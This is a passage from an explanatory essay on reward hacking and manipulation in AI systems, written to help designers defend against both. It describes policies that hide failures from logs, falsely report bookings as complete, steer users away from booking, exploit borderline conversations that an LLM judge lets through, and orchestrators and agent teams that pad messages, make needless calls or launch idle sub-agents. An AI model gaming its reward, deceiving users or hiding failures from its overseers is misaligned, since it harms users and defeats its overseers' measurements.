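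Engineers can protect an unstable part by other means, such as a limiter that holds A's load to 3. This is harder when nobody can say what the right state is. Designers call a person's beliefs delicate partly because they can't write a good reward for them, and this also makes it hard to set a limit on how far the beliefs may change. Designers might instead limit the means of influence, for instance by capping how often a recommender shows someone the same topic.

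Cutting the path does have an advantage over penalizing every change. A recommender penalized whenever someone's interests changed would have an incentive to stop people from changing their minds, even after hearing a good argument. With the path cut, it has no incentive to change people's interests or to keep them the same.

The calculation also needs a lot of information. Designers can't learn from experiments alone what the reward would have been with the path cut, except for effects within a single step, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to draw the right diagram, and *Characterizing Manipulation* warns that the right one may be ambiguous or counterintuitive. For policy A, engineers would have to estimate the failures that B didn't log. If they can do that well, they can penalize A for the estimated failures and ignore the log.

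### How teams of language models game their rewards

Rewards for good teamwork can invite the same kind of gaming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among sub-agents. Orchestrators can settle into doing all the work alone, so the developers paid a bonus for launching sub-agents. This created a risk that the orchestrator would launch many of them without dividing the task in any useful way, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The full reward is

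r = performance + λ₁ × (bonus for launching sub-agents) + λ₂ × (rate of finished subtasks)

The last term discourages launching sub-agents that never finish their work, but an orchestrator could still satisfy it by handing out trivial subtasks. The developers reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, which left performance as the only goal at the end. The bonuses were no longer needed by then if the orchestrator had learned when to share the work.

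They also limited the number of "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. If an orchestrator takes one step to launch four sub-agents that work for 10 steps each, the total is 11 critical steps. Adding 20 idle sub-agents leaves the total at 11, so the orchestrator gains nothing on this measure. Splitting the same 40 steps of useful work evenly among eight sub-agents would cut the total to 6.

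*SwarmBench* (2026) confirms that the number of active agents is a poor measure of how much time they save. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time compared with doing the same work in sequence. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time and ran only a moderate number of agents.

Besides idle sub-agents and free-riding, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists three other ways that teams game their rewards:

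- If a judge scores each message, agents may write longer messages to collect partial credit. One method instead rewards a debate for reaching a resolution.
- If successful tool calls earn reward, agents may make many calls they don't need. Some methods count a call only if it contributes to the final result.
- If the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, both may drift together until its scores tell the designers little. One project trained its critic against a program that checks formal proofs, so its feedback didn't depend only on another model's opinion.

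According to the survey, published work has reported all five problems, but researchers have directly measured at least two of them, so their overall frequency is unclear. The survey also suggests that adding reward terms gives agents more ways to cheat. Reported improvements seem smaller for methods with many terms, but these methods use different baselines and tests, so the survey presents this only as a hypothesis.

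### Making the measures harder to game

One reply is to adopt the losses-only rule from *Be Considerate*, which would stop a recommender from earning extra by making satisfied users even easier to please. But a policy could still hide losses. A's charge already covers only losses, yet A can raise its reward from 9 to 25 if none of B's failures reach the log.

A better answer for machines is to take measurements that the policy can't manipulate. B's engineers could send their own test queries from another computer and time the replies. A could then reduce the measured delay only by putting less load on B, provided it couldn't tell when the tests were coming. Similarly, in the booking experiment, a company could check whether a reservation exists instead of asking the user, who may not discover that it's missing until reaching the airport. The company would also have to count users who left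 without booking, or the policy could still raise its score by steering them away.

People's opinions are harder to separate from the policy's influence because the policy talks to the people who give them. Williams and colleagues used a separate language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding the rejected conversations as negative examples helped in some cases, but none of the four filtering methods was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge could detect most of the harmful answers, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the judge let through.

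Engineers can also evaluate the policy on measures they didn't use in training. This would catch A's hidden failures if the separate test queries showed B slowing down while the log looked clean. But the evaluation has to cover the people the policy affects. Williams and colleagues' models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the scores didn't differ at all. Mixing ordinary safety examples into training improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data.

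A random sample of 149 real conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one user from a group that makes up 2% of the population. A standard test without such users won't find the problem, no matter how many conversations it includes. Even when the right conversations are included, someone has to recognize the harm, and the language-model judges often missed subtle steering.

Separate measures also stop being independent if a team repeatedly uses them to choose which version to keep. Krueger and colleagues' agents never trained directly on future rewards, but selection still favoured agents that obtained those rewards. B's engineers could guard against this by reserving some test queries for occasional audits and replacing any that have influenced the choice between versions of A.
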